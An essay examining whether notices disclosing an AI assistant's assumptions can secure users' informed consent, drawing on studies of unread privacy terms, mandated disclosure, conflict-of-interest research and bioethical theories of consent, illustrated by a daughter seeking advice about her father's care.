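*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) describes an experiment in which 543 undergraduates signed up for NameDrop, a social network that the researchers had invented. Of these participants, 74% joined without opening the privacy policy. Everyone had to pass through the terms of service, which should have taken about 16 minutes to read, but the median participant spent 14 seconds there. The terms let NameDrop share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. The researchers report that 98% of participants missed these clauses and 93% accepted the terms.

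The result was similar among older people, who often say in surveys that they read such documents. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) recruited 500 Americans aged 50 or over for *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted.

These participants had little at stake. They thought they were reviewing a site before its launch, and the instructions said their accounts could be deleted afterwards. A few may have noticed the kidney clause and assumed no court would enforce it. But people behave similarly outside experiments. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of software companies in which fewer than 0.2% of more than 48,000 users opened the terms, and those who did spent about 30 seconds on them.

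Showing people the text directly helps somewhat. In a 2013 experiment that the same paper describes, almost 80% of those who got only a link to a policy agreed without clicking it. Another group saw the 451-word policy itself and spent close to a minute on it.

Length and difficulty are only part of the explanation. Obar (2016), in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner also called *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, reports that most participants saw the policies as an obstacle to what they had come to do. The daughter has come for advice about her father, and a notice about that advice is more relevant to her purpose than a privacy policy is to making friends. She might spend more than 14 seconds on it, but she would still want the answer first.

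### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2010) use evidence of this kind to argue broadly against laws that make a company or professional give everyone a standard package of information. They accept that information can help people decide. But they say such a law works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies supply it properly, and readers find it, understand it and use it well, and each of these is hard.

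"The Failure of Mandated Disclosure" describes two kinds of overload. A single long notice can contain more than people can keep in mind. Notices also add up, which the paper calls the accumulation problem. Lawmakers consider each notice by itself, but readers meet it along with all the others and everything else they have to do that day. A one-minute notice about an assistant's assumptions seems reasonable alone, but less so when the bank, the pharmacy and the phone company each send a one-minute notice too.

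Some of their evidence concerns people who did read the disclosures. In one study, people choosing a health plan saw that some plans had high hospitalisation rates for pneumonia. They thought this meant the plans approved hospital treatment generously, when it pointed to a failure to vaccinate. The figure was correct, but readers lacked the background knowledge to interpret it. The daughter could make a similar mistake if she read that her assistant "gives great weight to autonomy". She might expect it to defend her father's wish to stay at home, although the autonomy in question is mainly her own.

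Readers can misinterpret even simple words. European guidelines on medicines used "common" for side effects that occur in 1 to 10% of patients, but patients on average took it to mean about 45%, and doctors about 25%. The "often" in "This assistant often recommends residential care" would be as easy to misinterpret. Percentages work better, but patients who received them also overestimated the risk.

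Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that plainer writing can solve the problem, because technical terms pack complicated ideas into few words. A writer who avoids the terms has to spell out the ideas, which makes the notice longer. Ben-Shahar (2014) sums up their verdict in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a post about their book of the same name, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

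Critics accept much of the evidence but reject the conclusion. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, the legal scholar Eric Orts points to disclosure rules that seem to work, such as those requiring fuel-economy figures for cars and financial reports from publicly traded companies. He also objects that the book treats Apple's iTunes terms as a failed disclosure, when much of that text is legal self-protection that private lawyers wrote on their own initiative. The same objection limits what NameDrop can show, because the researchers adapted its terms from LinkedIn's, which weren't designed to help readers make decisions. Orts's examples of tax returns and passports are less convincing, because individuals supply that information and governments employ people to read it.

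In *TMI?*, a book review, Bubb (2015) argues that researchers should test each disclosure and keep those that work. He adds that a notice can change behaviour without informing anyone. When Starbucks displayed calorie counts, the average purchase contained 6% fewer calories, but a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the numbers. The display may simply have reminded them to think about calories.

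That may be enough for public health, but probably not for disclosing an assistant's assumptions. A notice that made the daughter warier of care homes without telling her anything about the advice would replace one unexplained influence with another.

### The transparency paradox

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Helen Nissenbaum explains why rewriting a privacy notice so often disappoints. Her example is online advertising that follows people from site to site. A full notice would have to describe who receives which information, under what conditions, and what they do with it. Only a handful of experts could piece that account together, and it would soon be out of date. A short notice, in the style of a nutrition label, would be easy to read but would leave out the details that matter to the reader.

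She calls this the transparency paradox: a notice is seldom both easy to understand and accurate about the practice it describes. "We balance safety, independence and family wellbeing" fits on a phone screen but would not help the daughter. To predict the advice, she needs to know how much risk outweighs her father's objection, whether her own exhaustion counts, and what happens when a brother disagrees. A notice that covered every family situation in this detail would be as long as a textbook.

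Nissenbaum allows for rare exceptions to the paradox. Simple assumptions are among them, such as the one about predictable hours in the job-offer example. The paradox applies when an assumption has many effects and different details matter to different readers.

### Someone has to select

A notice could reproduce some of the list's 200 entries in full and leave out the rest. Suppose that three of them bear on the daughter's question, and that the notice shows ten chosen at random. These numbers are invented. The probability that it contains none of the three is

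(190/200) × (189/199) × (188/198) ≈ 0.857

The notice therefore contains nothing relevant to her in about 86% of cases, and it contains all three relevant entries in about 1 in 11,000. If she recognises the importance of a relevant entry only half the time, she has about a 7% chance of learning anything she can use.

Adding entries improves the odds slowly. The notice would need 42 entries for a better than even chance of including at least one of the three, and 126 for a 95% chance. At 40 words each, 126 entries come to about 5,000 words, or 20 minutes' reading, and make up most of the full list.

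Any sensible way of choosing which assumptions to disclose requires a view about what matters. Ben-Shahar and Schneider illustrate this with the side effects of aspirin, which range from heartburn and hives to intestinal bleeding and life-threatening allergic reactions. A doctor who can mention only a few has to choose between the most likely and the most serious. Ben-Shahar and Schneider find that lawmakers have no good criteria for deciding what to leave out.

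Anyone deciding which of an assistant's assumptions to disclose faces a similar choice. Disclosing the ones that affect the most answers would probably fill the notice with assumptions about what counts as a clear explanation or a reliable source. Disclosing the ones that change advice the most would help the daughter more, but to find them, someone would have to compare the advice with and without each assumption, for many kinds of question.

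The selector's own assumptions also affect which entries users see. An editor who thinks of a care decision as a conflict between two people's interests would mark "favours safety over independence" as relevant to the daughter's question. The same editor might consider "treats persons as separate" a philosophical point and leave it out, even though the entry is true, tested and already on the list. Compiling a complete list therefore does not solve the problem of shared assumptions, because an editor who shares them may still leave them out when shortening it.

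### Whether a warning changes anything

Experiments on human advisers suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can make their advice worse. Disclosure is meant to let people discount biased advice, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that people generally discount it too little, even when they know about the conflict. Disclosure can also make advisers more biased. They feel entitled to exaggerate once they have warned the client, and they exaggerate to offset the discount they expect the client to apply. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines these two motives in further experiments.

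A little arithmetic shows how the effects combine. Let *T* be the true value of something, *b* the amount by which the adviser exaggerates it and *d* the amount the listener takes off. Her estimate is then

*T* + *b* − *d*

If she starts out discounting too little, disclosure can bring her closer to the truth only if her discount, *d*, grows by more than the adviser's exaggeration, *b*. Suppose that without disclosure he exaggerates by 20 and she takes off 5, so she is wrong by 15. With disclosure, he exaggerates by 35 and she takes off 12, so she is more sceptical but wrong by 23.

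This sum leaves out some of the ways listeners react to disclosure. Sah and colleagues found in 2013 that disclosure can lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure they feel to follow it. If the pressure comes from not wanting to offend the adviser, it may be weaker when the adviser is a computer program.

The effect on advisers applies most directly to the people who deploy an assistant. A chain of care homes that displayed "This service belongs to a care-home company" might feel free to instruct its assistant to promote residential care more strongly because it had warned everyone. It is less clear whether a model's own text can affect its advice in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues sometimes got more sycophantic replies after asking for assumptions, but the changed prompt alone could have caused this.

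Some experiments find no harm from disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss studies in which feedback, penalties or social norms reduced its perverse effects. They doubt that these results apply widely, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine, where bias is often unintentional. Much of an assistant's slant is also unintended, and every sentence of a slanted answer may be true, so even a user who has been warned may not find a lie to discount.

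Another weakness of general warnings is that they push everyone's beliefs in the same direction, as Bubb shows with cigarette labels. In survey data he analysed, smokers estimated how many of every 100 smokers would die of a smoking-related illness. The right answer was about 50, and 41.5% of them guessed too low. A frightening picture raises everyone's estimate, which corrects those smokers but misleads the majority, who were right or guessed too high. Similarly, a warning that "this assistant may be biased towards safety" could help users who trust the assistant too much, but those who already discount everything it says would discount it even more.

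A specific figure can correct both readers who imagine a huge bias and readers who imagine none. For example, an auditor might find that an assistant recommends residential care in 60 of 100 test cases, while experienced social workers recommend it in 45. Both groups would learn that the assistant has a moderate bias. To find out whether a notice with this figure works, researchers would have to compare the decisions of people who read it with those of people who received advice without the slant. Asking readers whether they trust the assistant less would not be enough, because a fall in trust could be too small, too large or misplaced.

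### Ways to reduce the burden

Developers could stop asking every user to read the same notice. The main alternatives differ in who chooses the information and whether they rely on the model to describe itself accurately.

| Remedy | Who selects | Does it need reliable self-report? |
|---|---|---|
| Layered notice: a short statement with the details behind a link | Whoever writes the short statement | No, if the content comes from audits |
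| Answers on request | The user picks the topic, the model picks the content | Yes, unless the model draws on a tested list |
| Full notices for journalists and auditors | The expert readers | No, if the content comes from records and tests |
| Several assistants side by side | Whoever chooses the assistants | No |

**Layered notices.** Few people would open the second layer, judging by the 0.2% who opened software companies' terms. The short statement therefore has to be useful by itself, and it could be if it changed with the topic. Suppose an editor sorted the 200 assumptions into 20 topics of ten each and filed all three relevant ones under the care of older relatives. The daughter would then see all three in a notice of ten entries. But if the editor filed the assumption about the separate person under philosophy, it would be as hidden from her as before.

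If the daughter can ask what an answer assumes, she gets a few sentences about her own case and doesn't have to search a list. If the answer itself stated its assumptions, she wouldn't even have to ask. Both approaches normally depend on the model's account of itself, which is often wrong. A developer could reduce that dependence by giving the model a list of assumptions that auditors had tested and asking it only to pick the entries relevant to the question. Every entry would then be true, but the model's choices would still need checking, since Betley and colleagues found that models' values affect which research papers they select. Auditors could check the choices with questions whose relevant entries they already knew.

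A notice for experts can include the details that Nissenbaum's short version leaves out, because length matters much less to people whose job is to read it. Orts describes company accounts as working this way. Few small investors study them, but markets react to them, and false statements expose the company to lawsuits and government action. Some volunteers already do this kind of reading for AI assistants. Neumann and colleagues note that online communities extract hidden system prompts and publish collections of them.

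A journalist who reads an assistant's full record will probably write about elections before care homes. Obar suggests another kind of intermediary, modelled on the tax help that lets millions of Canadians deal with complicated financial records every year. A carers' association could go through the record for the daughter and tell its members about the few assumptions that affect advice on ageing parents. It knows its members' questions better than a developer does. An association of three-generation households would probably choose different entries, and publishing both selections would make each one's omissions easier to see.

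Clients seldom get a second opinion on advice from someone with a conflict of interest, partly because it takes time and money and might insult the first adviser. Consulting a second AI assistant takes almost no time or money and carries no risk of insult. Some evidence also suggests that competition can partly replace disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who told clients what jars of coins were worth and had an interest in talking up a particular jar. They conclude that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. However, anyone can check a jar's value by counting the coins, whereas the daughter will never find out how her father would have fared in the other home, so she can see that two assistants disagree but can't tell which to trust.

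Rival assistants would probably also share the concept of the separate person, so their agreement could make the concept look like common sense. The auditor's pair of assistants, an ordinary one and a copy instructed to start from the household, would help the daughter more. She could read their two 400-word answers in about three minutes.

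## Whether disclosure makes consent informed

Suppose the daughter reads a short notice that comes with the advice about her father. She learns that the assistant tends to put protection from falls ahead of a parent's wish to stay at home, and that it treats the person typing as the one who decides. She also learns that the advice probably rests on other assumptions that nobody has identified yet. She presses a button marked "I understand and agree". Whether she has given informed consent depends on what consent requires, which philosophers and lawyers have argued about for decades, mostly in connection with medicine.

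### The elements of informed consent

Most writers divide informed consent into five elements. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), lists them as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. A patient gives informed consent when someone tells her what matters, she understands it, nobody controls her choice, she is able to decide, and she agrees.

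Competence here means the ability to perform a particular task. It comes in degrees, and someone may be competent to make one decision but not another. Faden and Beauchamp remark that an experienced surgeon is probably more competent to consent to surgery than a frightened young soldier. The daughter runs her own life well, but late in the evening, after a call from the hospital, fear may make her less competent, as it does the soldier.

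Faden and Beauchamp treat authorisation as central to consent, because people can go along with a proposal without authorising it. A child who submits to a school principal's spanking, for example, gives no permission for it. Authorising something means using one's own authority to let another person act, and taking on some responsibility for what follows.

They also distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". In the first, it is an autonomous authorisation, which means that the person substantially understands what she is agreeing to, is substantially free of others' control, and intentionally authorises it. In the second, it is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Consent can meet one definition without meeting the other. In one of their examples, a 19-year-old gives her twin sister a kidney after long thought, in a state where nobody under 21 can legally consent to surgery. She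 has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

The daughter's click could easily satisfy a rule like North Carolina's. Faden and Beauchamp suggest that, other things being equal, one set of such rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them and accepts fewer agreements that are not autonomous. If 100 of 1,000 users understand a notice (the figures are invented), a button accepts all 1,000, including the 900 who do not understand. A short quiz might pass 80 of the 100 who understand and only 45 of the 900 who do not. The quiz wrongly accepts fewer agreements but turns away 20 people who understand, so their criteria do not rank the two, and someone still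 has to decide which mistake matters more.

### What there is to consent to

Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, define it in these terms. For a person *P*, something she does *A*, and another party's act *φ*:

*A* is valid consent to *φ* if and only if, by doing *A*, *P* waives her right against *φ*

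A patient who agrees to a blood test waives her right not to have a needle put in her arm. It is less clear what the daughter waives, because giving her the advice she asked for does not in itself wrong her. She does have a claim that advisers not deceive her or secretly steer her for their own benefit, and perhaps a weaker claim to know an adviser's views. If the assistant also acts for her, for instance by sending her father's medical details to a care home, she authorises that action in the ordinary sense.

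Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, though they accept that it could extend to hiring an agent or having an appliance repaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that sellers in most commercial transactions have no legal duty to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer understands it. Applying the medical standard to an AI assistant therefore needs a reason.

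One reason is that, according to the encyclopedia, the need for thorough consent tends to grow as an intervention becomes riskier, more consequential, more controversial in its values or more private, and as the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. Most of these conditions apply to the care-home question, especially if a chain of care homes runs the assistant, while few apply to a recipe for soup.

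### Four accounts of the same click

On Faden and Beauchamp's account, the daughter's consent requires her to understand the notice substantially but not fully, so assumptions she doesn't know about do not automatically invalidate her consent. Much depends on how important those assumptions are. If knowing about the household concept would have changed her whole approach to the question, it is doubtful that she substantially understood what she was relying on.

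Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, treat consent as a way of waiving particular claims while keeping others. The daughter could waive her claim to equal space for both options, for example, and keep her claim that nobody lie to her. They argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that making it more specific does not always make it ethically better. The Stanford encyclopedia attributes to them the argument that people need ready access to information if they suspect abuse, but do not need to take in every risk beforehand. An audit record that she or her brother could consult would meet that need for the known assumptions, but for unknown ones it could list only what the auditors tested.

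Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), object that autonomous authorisation requires too much of the person seeking consent. Researchers would not know when they could rely on someone's agreement, and their responsibility for what participants understand would have no reasonable limit. Miller and Wertheimer ask instead whether the transaction was fair. According to PRIM&R's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, their model does not require comprehension for valid consent. This suits a developer that cannot interview each of its hundreds of millions of users. If the developer gave the daughter a plain notice and a real chance to think about it, her failure to read carefully would not make the exchange unfair.

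In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) use a pair of cases to argue that what a person must understand to give valid consent is separate from what the other party must disclose. A researcher is testing a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case she knows only of A and B, and she tells the participant about both and warns that there may be unknown risks. In the second she also knows about C but says the same thing. The participant understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. His understanding cannot explain the difference, so it must lie in what the researcher did, because she controlled his decision in the second case by withholding C.

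People can commit this wrong without bad intentions. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients and told them it was a skin test for immunity. They left out the word "cancer" because they thought it would frighten people needlessly. Bromwich and Millum count this as fraudulent disclosure, and they treat the researchers' fear of a bad reaction as evidence that the patients would have wanted to know. A developer that leaves an assumption out of its notice to avoid confusing users may have no better reason.

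In *Informed Consent* (2021), Millum and Bromwich say that the person asking for consent must disclose something if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to be told. The consenting person needs to understand much less: that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is agreeing to.

These accounts lead to different conclusions about actual patients. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials. In it, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their cancer, another 40% were unsure, and 64% failed to recognise that a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent requires understanding everything that doctors ought to disclose, many of these patients did not give it, but Millum and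 Bromwich think many of them may have given valid consent.

In the table, a candid developer tells the daughter every relevant assumption it knows of. A secretive developer gives her the same notice but withholds an audit finding that the assistant almost never suggests that a parent move in with a relative. The four accounts concern medicine and research, so the table's verdicts come from applying them to a new case.

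| Account | Candid developer, daughter understands the notice | Candid developer, daughter skims it | Secretive developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous authorisation | Valid, unless the unknown assumptions are central to her decision | Invalid | Probably invalid |
| Waiver of specific claims | Valid for the claims she set aside | Valid, if she knew which claims those were and can look up the rest | Invalid, if the omission deceives her |
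| Fair transaction | Valid | Valid, if she had a fair chance to read it | Invalid, because she was treated unfairly |
| Separate disclosure and understanding | Valid | Valid, if she knew what she was agreeing to and how to refuse | Invalid, if she could reasonably expect to be told |

The main disagreement is about users who skim, and it matters a lot because so few people read notices. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* defends the stricter position, on which informed consent basically means autonomous authorisation. But even the more lenient position does not let developers rely on a link that nobody opens. Bromwich and Millum hold that a researcher must give people a fair opportunity to understand, and must allow for any common misunderstanding she knows of, such as the belief that a trial exists to treat the people in it. Likewise, a developer that knows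 its users think the assistant is neutral would have to allow for that belief.

Millum and Bromwich's three conditions for disclosure also leave a gap. If developers never disclose background assumptions, users may stop expecting them to, and those lowered expectations would then seem to excuse the lack of disclosure. The word "reasonably" may close this gap if it refers to what people are entitled to expect rather than what they have become used to.

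The other gap is harder to close because a developer's staff may know that the assistant treats relatives as separate individuals but see no reason to mention it, since they think of families that way themselves. They have withheld nothing they had reason to think relevant, so the daughter's consent is valid in the sense that nobody cheated her, but she may still not have known what shaped the advice.

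The three legal standards for disclosure in medicine that the Stanford encyclopedia describes would not have caught the omission either. A professional standard requires whatever members of the profession customarily mention, and here they would mention nothing about households. A reasonable-person standard depends on whose idea of a reasonable person the court uses. An individual standard covers whatever the particular patient would find relevant, given her values. This last standard comes closest, but to meet it the developer would have to find out that the daughter might care about an alternative she has never considered.

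### Consenting to acknowledged ignorance

Medicine has a close precedent for consenting to something nobody can describe yet. People give blood or tissue to a biobank, which stores it for studies that researchers may not think of for years. Since 2018, American federal rules have let donors agree to future research without approving each study.

*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* distinguishes blanket consent, which permits any future use, from broad consent, which also covers unspecified studies but limits them through governance, risk restrictions and ethics board review. UK Biobank, a large British research collection, uses broad consent. Critics say such agreements are too vague to count as informed. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* reports the reply that donors consent to a system of governance rather than directly to research. They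 consider whether to trust it, and some of them should sit on the committee that runs it.

In a study that Millum and Bromwich describe, a panel of experts agreed on the facts people must understand to give valid consent to biobank research. A third of potential participants failed to understand at least one of them, even after review and retesting. For several of these facts, more than 30% of the experts were then unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them.

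The Stanford encyclopedia also mentions philosophers who think that consent remains valid if patients know that they understand poorly and either suspend judgement or prefer to go ahead anyway. The last sentence of the daughter's notice therefore has some value. She might otherwise believe that the two listed assumptions were the only ones, but now she can treat the advice as provisional and ask someone else before she rings a care home.

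So people can consent to acknowledged ignorance, but the biobank's safeguards do not transfer easily to an assistant. An ethics board can read a study proposal before anyone uses the samples. An unidentified assumption already affects the assistant's answers, and a board cannot review it because nobody has noticed it. An equivalent safeguard would require a funded, continuing search for such assumptions, a duty to publish what it finds, and limits on how the assistant may be used in the meantime. Without these, agreeing to "other assumptions not yet identified" is closer to blanket consent.

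Unlike the donors, the daughter also has to judge the assistant after it has influenced how she sees the question. Research on a stored sample doesn't affect the donor's judgement when she decides whether to withdraw.

Tiered consent, one of several biobank schemes that give donors finer control, lets them approve some categories of research and refuse others. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* objects that these categories often overlap. Public institutions do much of their research with private partners, so nobody can reliably apply a donor's choice to allow only "public" research. A menu that let the daughter accept an assistant's factual assumptions and decline its values would fail in the same way, because "He is vulnerable" is both a factual assumption and a value judgment.

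In dynamic consent, researchers ask participants for consent again for each new study. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* describes the model's implicit rationale as the view that more choice and control are ethically better, while *Dynamic consent* argues against the model. If an AI assistant used this model, users would receive a new consent request whenever auditors found another assumption, and these requests would accumulate as other notices do.

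Meta-consent fits better. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* explains that it lets donors choose how specific their consent should be for each kind of research, and change their choices at any time. The daughter might want no notices about recipes and a full notice about anything that affects her father. *The Right to Know* adapts the idea to medical findings that turn up by chance, so that people can knowingly accept information they may misunderstand. The same kind of acceptance would be an honest basis for sending someone audit results written for experts.

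### When someone else chooses the assistant

An employer might require a social worker to use an assistant when she assesses old people's needs. She sees the same notice and presses the same button as any other user, but she cannot open the case file otherwise. She has assented to the assistant only as a child assents to a spanking, so it would be odd to say that she authorised it.

It is less clear whether her employer coerced her. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, most philosophers define coercing someone, roughly, as threatening that she will end up much worse off than she is now or ought to be if she refuses. An employer may choose its own software, and nobody thinks that clerks must consent to a filing system. Consent can also be valid when a person has no good alternative. For example, a rich patient whose only hope is one very unpleasant drug can still agree to take it. The encyclopedia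 reports Miller and Wertheimer's view that consent is not voluntary enough only when the offer itself unfairly reduces a person's options. By that test, an applicant who accepts a job knowing about the assistant has gained an option. But an employee of ten years who must now rely on the assistant or leave can no longer keep her job without it, and we would still have to decide whether her employer took that option away unfairly.

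In a school, the person asking for consent also has more power than the person giving it, and is often more competent to judge what is being agreed to. A pupil of 14 may be able to decide whether to practise French vocabulary with an assistant, but not to judge how an AI history tutor's assumptions will affect her over several years. She may also fear that she will get lower marks if she refuses, even if her teacher would never mark her down for it. In medicine, many people doubt a patient's consent when her own doctor asks her to join his research study, because she could reasonably fear that he will treat her worse if she refuses.

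In another of the encyclopedia's examples, researchers offer a poor patient an expensive drug only if he joins their trial, which puts his consent in doubt. If they give him the drug whether or not he joins, his decision becomes more voluntary. Similarly, the employer could let the social worker do her assessments without the assistant, at no penalty to her. If it can't offer that, it should not collect her agreement. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, someone who authorises an act takes on some responsibility for it, and an employer has no right to shift responsibility to staff who had no choice.

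### Advice that changes the person who agreed to it

People may use an assistant for years. Suppose a daughter begins with a strong sense that her father's troubles belong to the whole family. After hundreds of conversations with the assistant about work, marriage and money, she sees him as one person with claims that compete with hers. If someone then discloses the assistant's individualist assumption to her, she approves of it.

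Her approval is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable, since the influence produced it. Her original agreement is not much better evidence, because she gave it without knowing how she would change. The Stanford encyclopedia discusses a similar problem with transformative experiences, which can radically change someone's values or core preferences and which nobody can fully understand in advance. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* examines this problem in a treatment that may have such effects.

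Millum and Bromwich would say that consent can be valid even when the person does not know the outcome. In one of their examples, a man has sex for the first time and finds it nothing like what films had led him to expect. His consent was valid because he knew what he was permitting. People likewise choose to go to university, join a church or have children without knowing how it will change them.

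However, students usually know that a university may change their minds, while the daughter thought she was getting help with practical problems. If she did not know that the conversations might alter her values, she did not consent to that change. Even if she knew, the right to withdraw consent, which protects patients who change their minds, would protect her poorly because the conversations might remove her wish to withdraw. A better safeguard would give her something to compare herself with, such as her own earlier account of what she owed her father, or a brother who has not used the assistant.

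### People who never agreed

Consent changes the rights of the people who take part in it. In Millum and Bromwich's example, if Yusef agrees to let Shannon kiss him, nobody else gains permission to do so. The daughter can waive her own claims but not those of her father, who never saw the notice even though the advice is about where he will live.

If the father is competent to decide, he is also protected because moving him requires his own agreement, whatever his daughter accepted on a screen. But by the time she talks to him, the advice may have determined which options she mentions and how she describes his falls.

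People have even less control over an assistant's effects on a whole society. Suppose an assistant makes each family that consults it slightly more likely to choose a care home. Over time, more homes open, fewer builders add a room for a grandparent, and voters come to regard residential care as normal. People who never use the assistant also live with these changes, and even perfect consent from every user could not have authorised the changes for them.

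Public health has long dealt with effects of this kind. Changes to traffic rules affect how many people die on the roads, but the Stanford encyclopedia notes that nobody thinks each citizen must consent to them. It also discusses research on anonymised medical records, where the main danger is a data breach, a risk few patients could assess. Individual consent protects people poorly in such research, and they need laws, technical safeguards and democratic decisions about the remaining risk. An assistant's assumptions are similar because the users who would have to consent are badly placed to judge them, and many of the people affected are not users.

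Another difficulty with using consent as the test is that asking for it may depend on the assumption it is meant to make acceptable. In Western medicine, informed consent leaves decisions about a patient's care to the patient. The encyclopedia mentions an alternative, which its supporters call Confucian, that leaves them to the family. A family that holds this view might object that asking the daughter to click "I agree" already treats her as a separate individual.

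### Teachers and newspapers

Perhaps consent is the wrong test. A history teacher influences what her pupils think matters, and nobody asks her to list her philosophical commitments first. Newspapers do not obtain informed consent from readers either. Teachers and editors could not list all their assumptions, for the same reasons that developers can't. If influence required full disclosure and consent, most teaching, journalism and friendship would be illegitimate.

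One reply is that an assistant reaches far more people than a teacher does. By itself this proves little, since a popular textbook or a national broadcaster also reaches millions. Scale matters more in combination with uniformity. Suppose that each adviser in a town leans towards or away from care homes, and that the leanings vary around a fair balance with a standard deviation *σ* of 10 points. If *n* advisers each see the same number of families, and their leanings correlate at *ρ*, the standard deviation of the town's average lean is

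*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

With 100 independent advisers, this is 1 point, because their leanings mostly cancel out. With one assistant for the whole town, it is 10. With five assistants whose leanings have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 9.2, so competition between them would barely help. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever advisers share most of their leanings.

Uniformity also makes assistants easier to audit, which the reply leaves out. An auditor can put thousands of questions to one assistant and publish the results, but nobody could do this with every teacher in a country. And assistants are not perfectly uniform, since deployers' instructions can change their answers.

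The other reply is that people have less chance to get to know an assistant than a teacher or a newspaper. Pupils see a teacher every week, hear about her from older children and notice what makes her angry. A newspaper has an owner, a reputation and rivals who point out its mistakes. The daughter sees only her own conversations. She cannot watch the assistant advise a family unlike hers, its answers may depend on what it infers about her, and an update may suddenly change it. Asking the assistant about itself helps little, because models describe their own behaviour badly.

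This seems the stronger reply, but it does not restore the case for consent. People rarely authorise a newspaper's assumptions, even when they know them well. They can, however, recognise its slant, complain, cancel their subscription and read something else, and in many countries the law holds publishers liable for certain false statements. Schools often work to a public curriculum and admit inspectors. The comparison therefore supports the objection, while the replies are reasons for closer outside scrutiny of an assistant than of a single teacher.

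### Using an assistant without full consent

If nobody can fully consent to an assistant's assumptions, consent alone cannot justify its use. Some duties hold whatever the user has agreed to. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, lying outright is wrong even where doctors need not inform patients fully. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong for an assistant to call a choice random when it was not, even if the terms of service allowed it.

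Researchers also have a duty to learn about the risks. In a variant of the drug example, the researcher tells the participant everything she knows but has missed risk D, which most specialists in her field have read about. Bromwich and Millum think that his consent may still be valid, because she did not control his decision, but that she has wronged him by failing to keep up. If she deliberately avoided finding out, she did control his decision. A similar duty should apply to developers, since a company could otherwise keep its notices honest by never testing anything. A developer whose assistant advises families has a duty to test that advice on different kinds of family, and announcing that unknown assumptions may exist does not fulfil it.

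Admitting to a secret does not always excuse keeping it. Bromwich and Millum imagine a researcher who takes money to sign a contract not to reveal a drug's risks, then tells participants that she has signed it. She was wrong to sign, because she already owed them the information. By contrast, she may refuse to discuss a colleague's marriage, provided she makes clear that she is withholding something. A developer's policy of withholding dangerous information resembles her refusal to discuss the marriage. If a care-home chain tells its assistant to favour residential care and keeps that instruction confidential, the case is closer to the contract, even if the chain admits that confidential instructions exist.

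Users can reasonably give up some protections. The daughter might ask the assistant to stop showing her the notices until she wants them again, and she loses little because she can reverse this. There may be other rights that nobody should be able to sign away. The encyclopedia gives the example of the right to leave a clinical trial. Leaving an assistant is easy for someone who uses it at home, much harder for the social worker, and impossible for the father, who was never a user.

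For this reason, a right to contest an assistant's assumptions matters as much as a right to stop using it, and people without an account should have that right too. The father, or an association that speaks for people like him, could report that the assistant never suggests a shared home and ask the developer to test the claim and publish an answer. If the developer replied that the pattern is real and that it intends to keep it, the father would at least know that the pattern was now the developer's choice.

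Someone outside the company also has to be able to check the answer. A committee like the biobank's could do this, with a wider membership that includes users, old people who receive care, relatives who give it and families who share a household. It would need access to test results and the power to make the company respond. Testing Treatments' *Rethinking informed consent* quotes Manson and O'Neill's hope that society will cut back the "juggernaut of informed consent requirements" in medicine. Supervision of this kind would let developers ask users for fewer agreements without reducing users' protection.

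Critics can fairly say that good supervision of the assistant does not put the daughter in charge. The Stanford encyclopedia makes this point about medicine, where most people would still want patients to decide even if institutions reliably kept doctors from abusing their power. A committee may protect her from an assistant that a care-home chain has slanted, but it cannot decide how much her father's wish to stay in his house should count.
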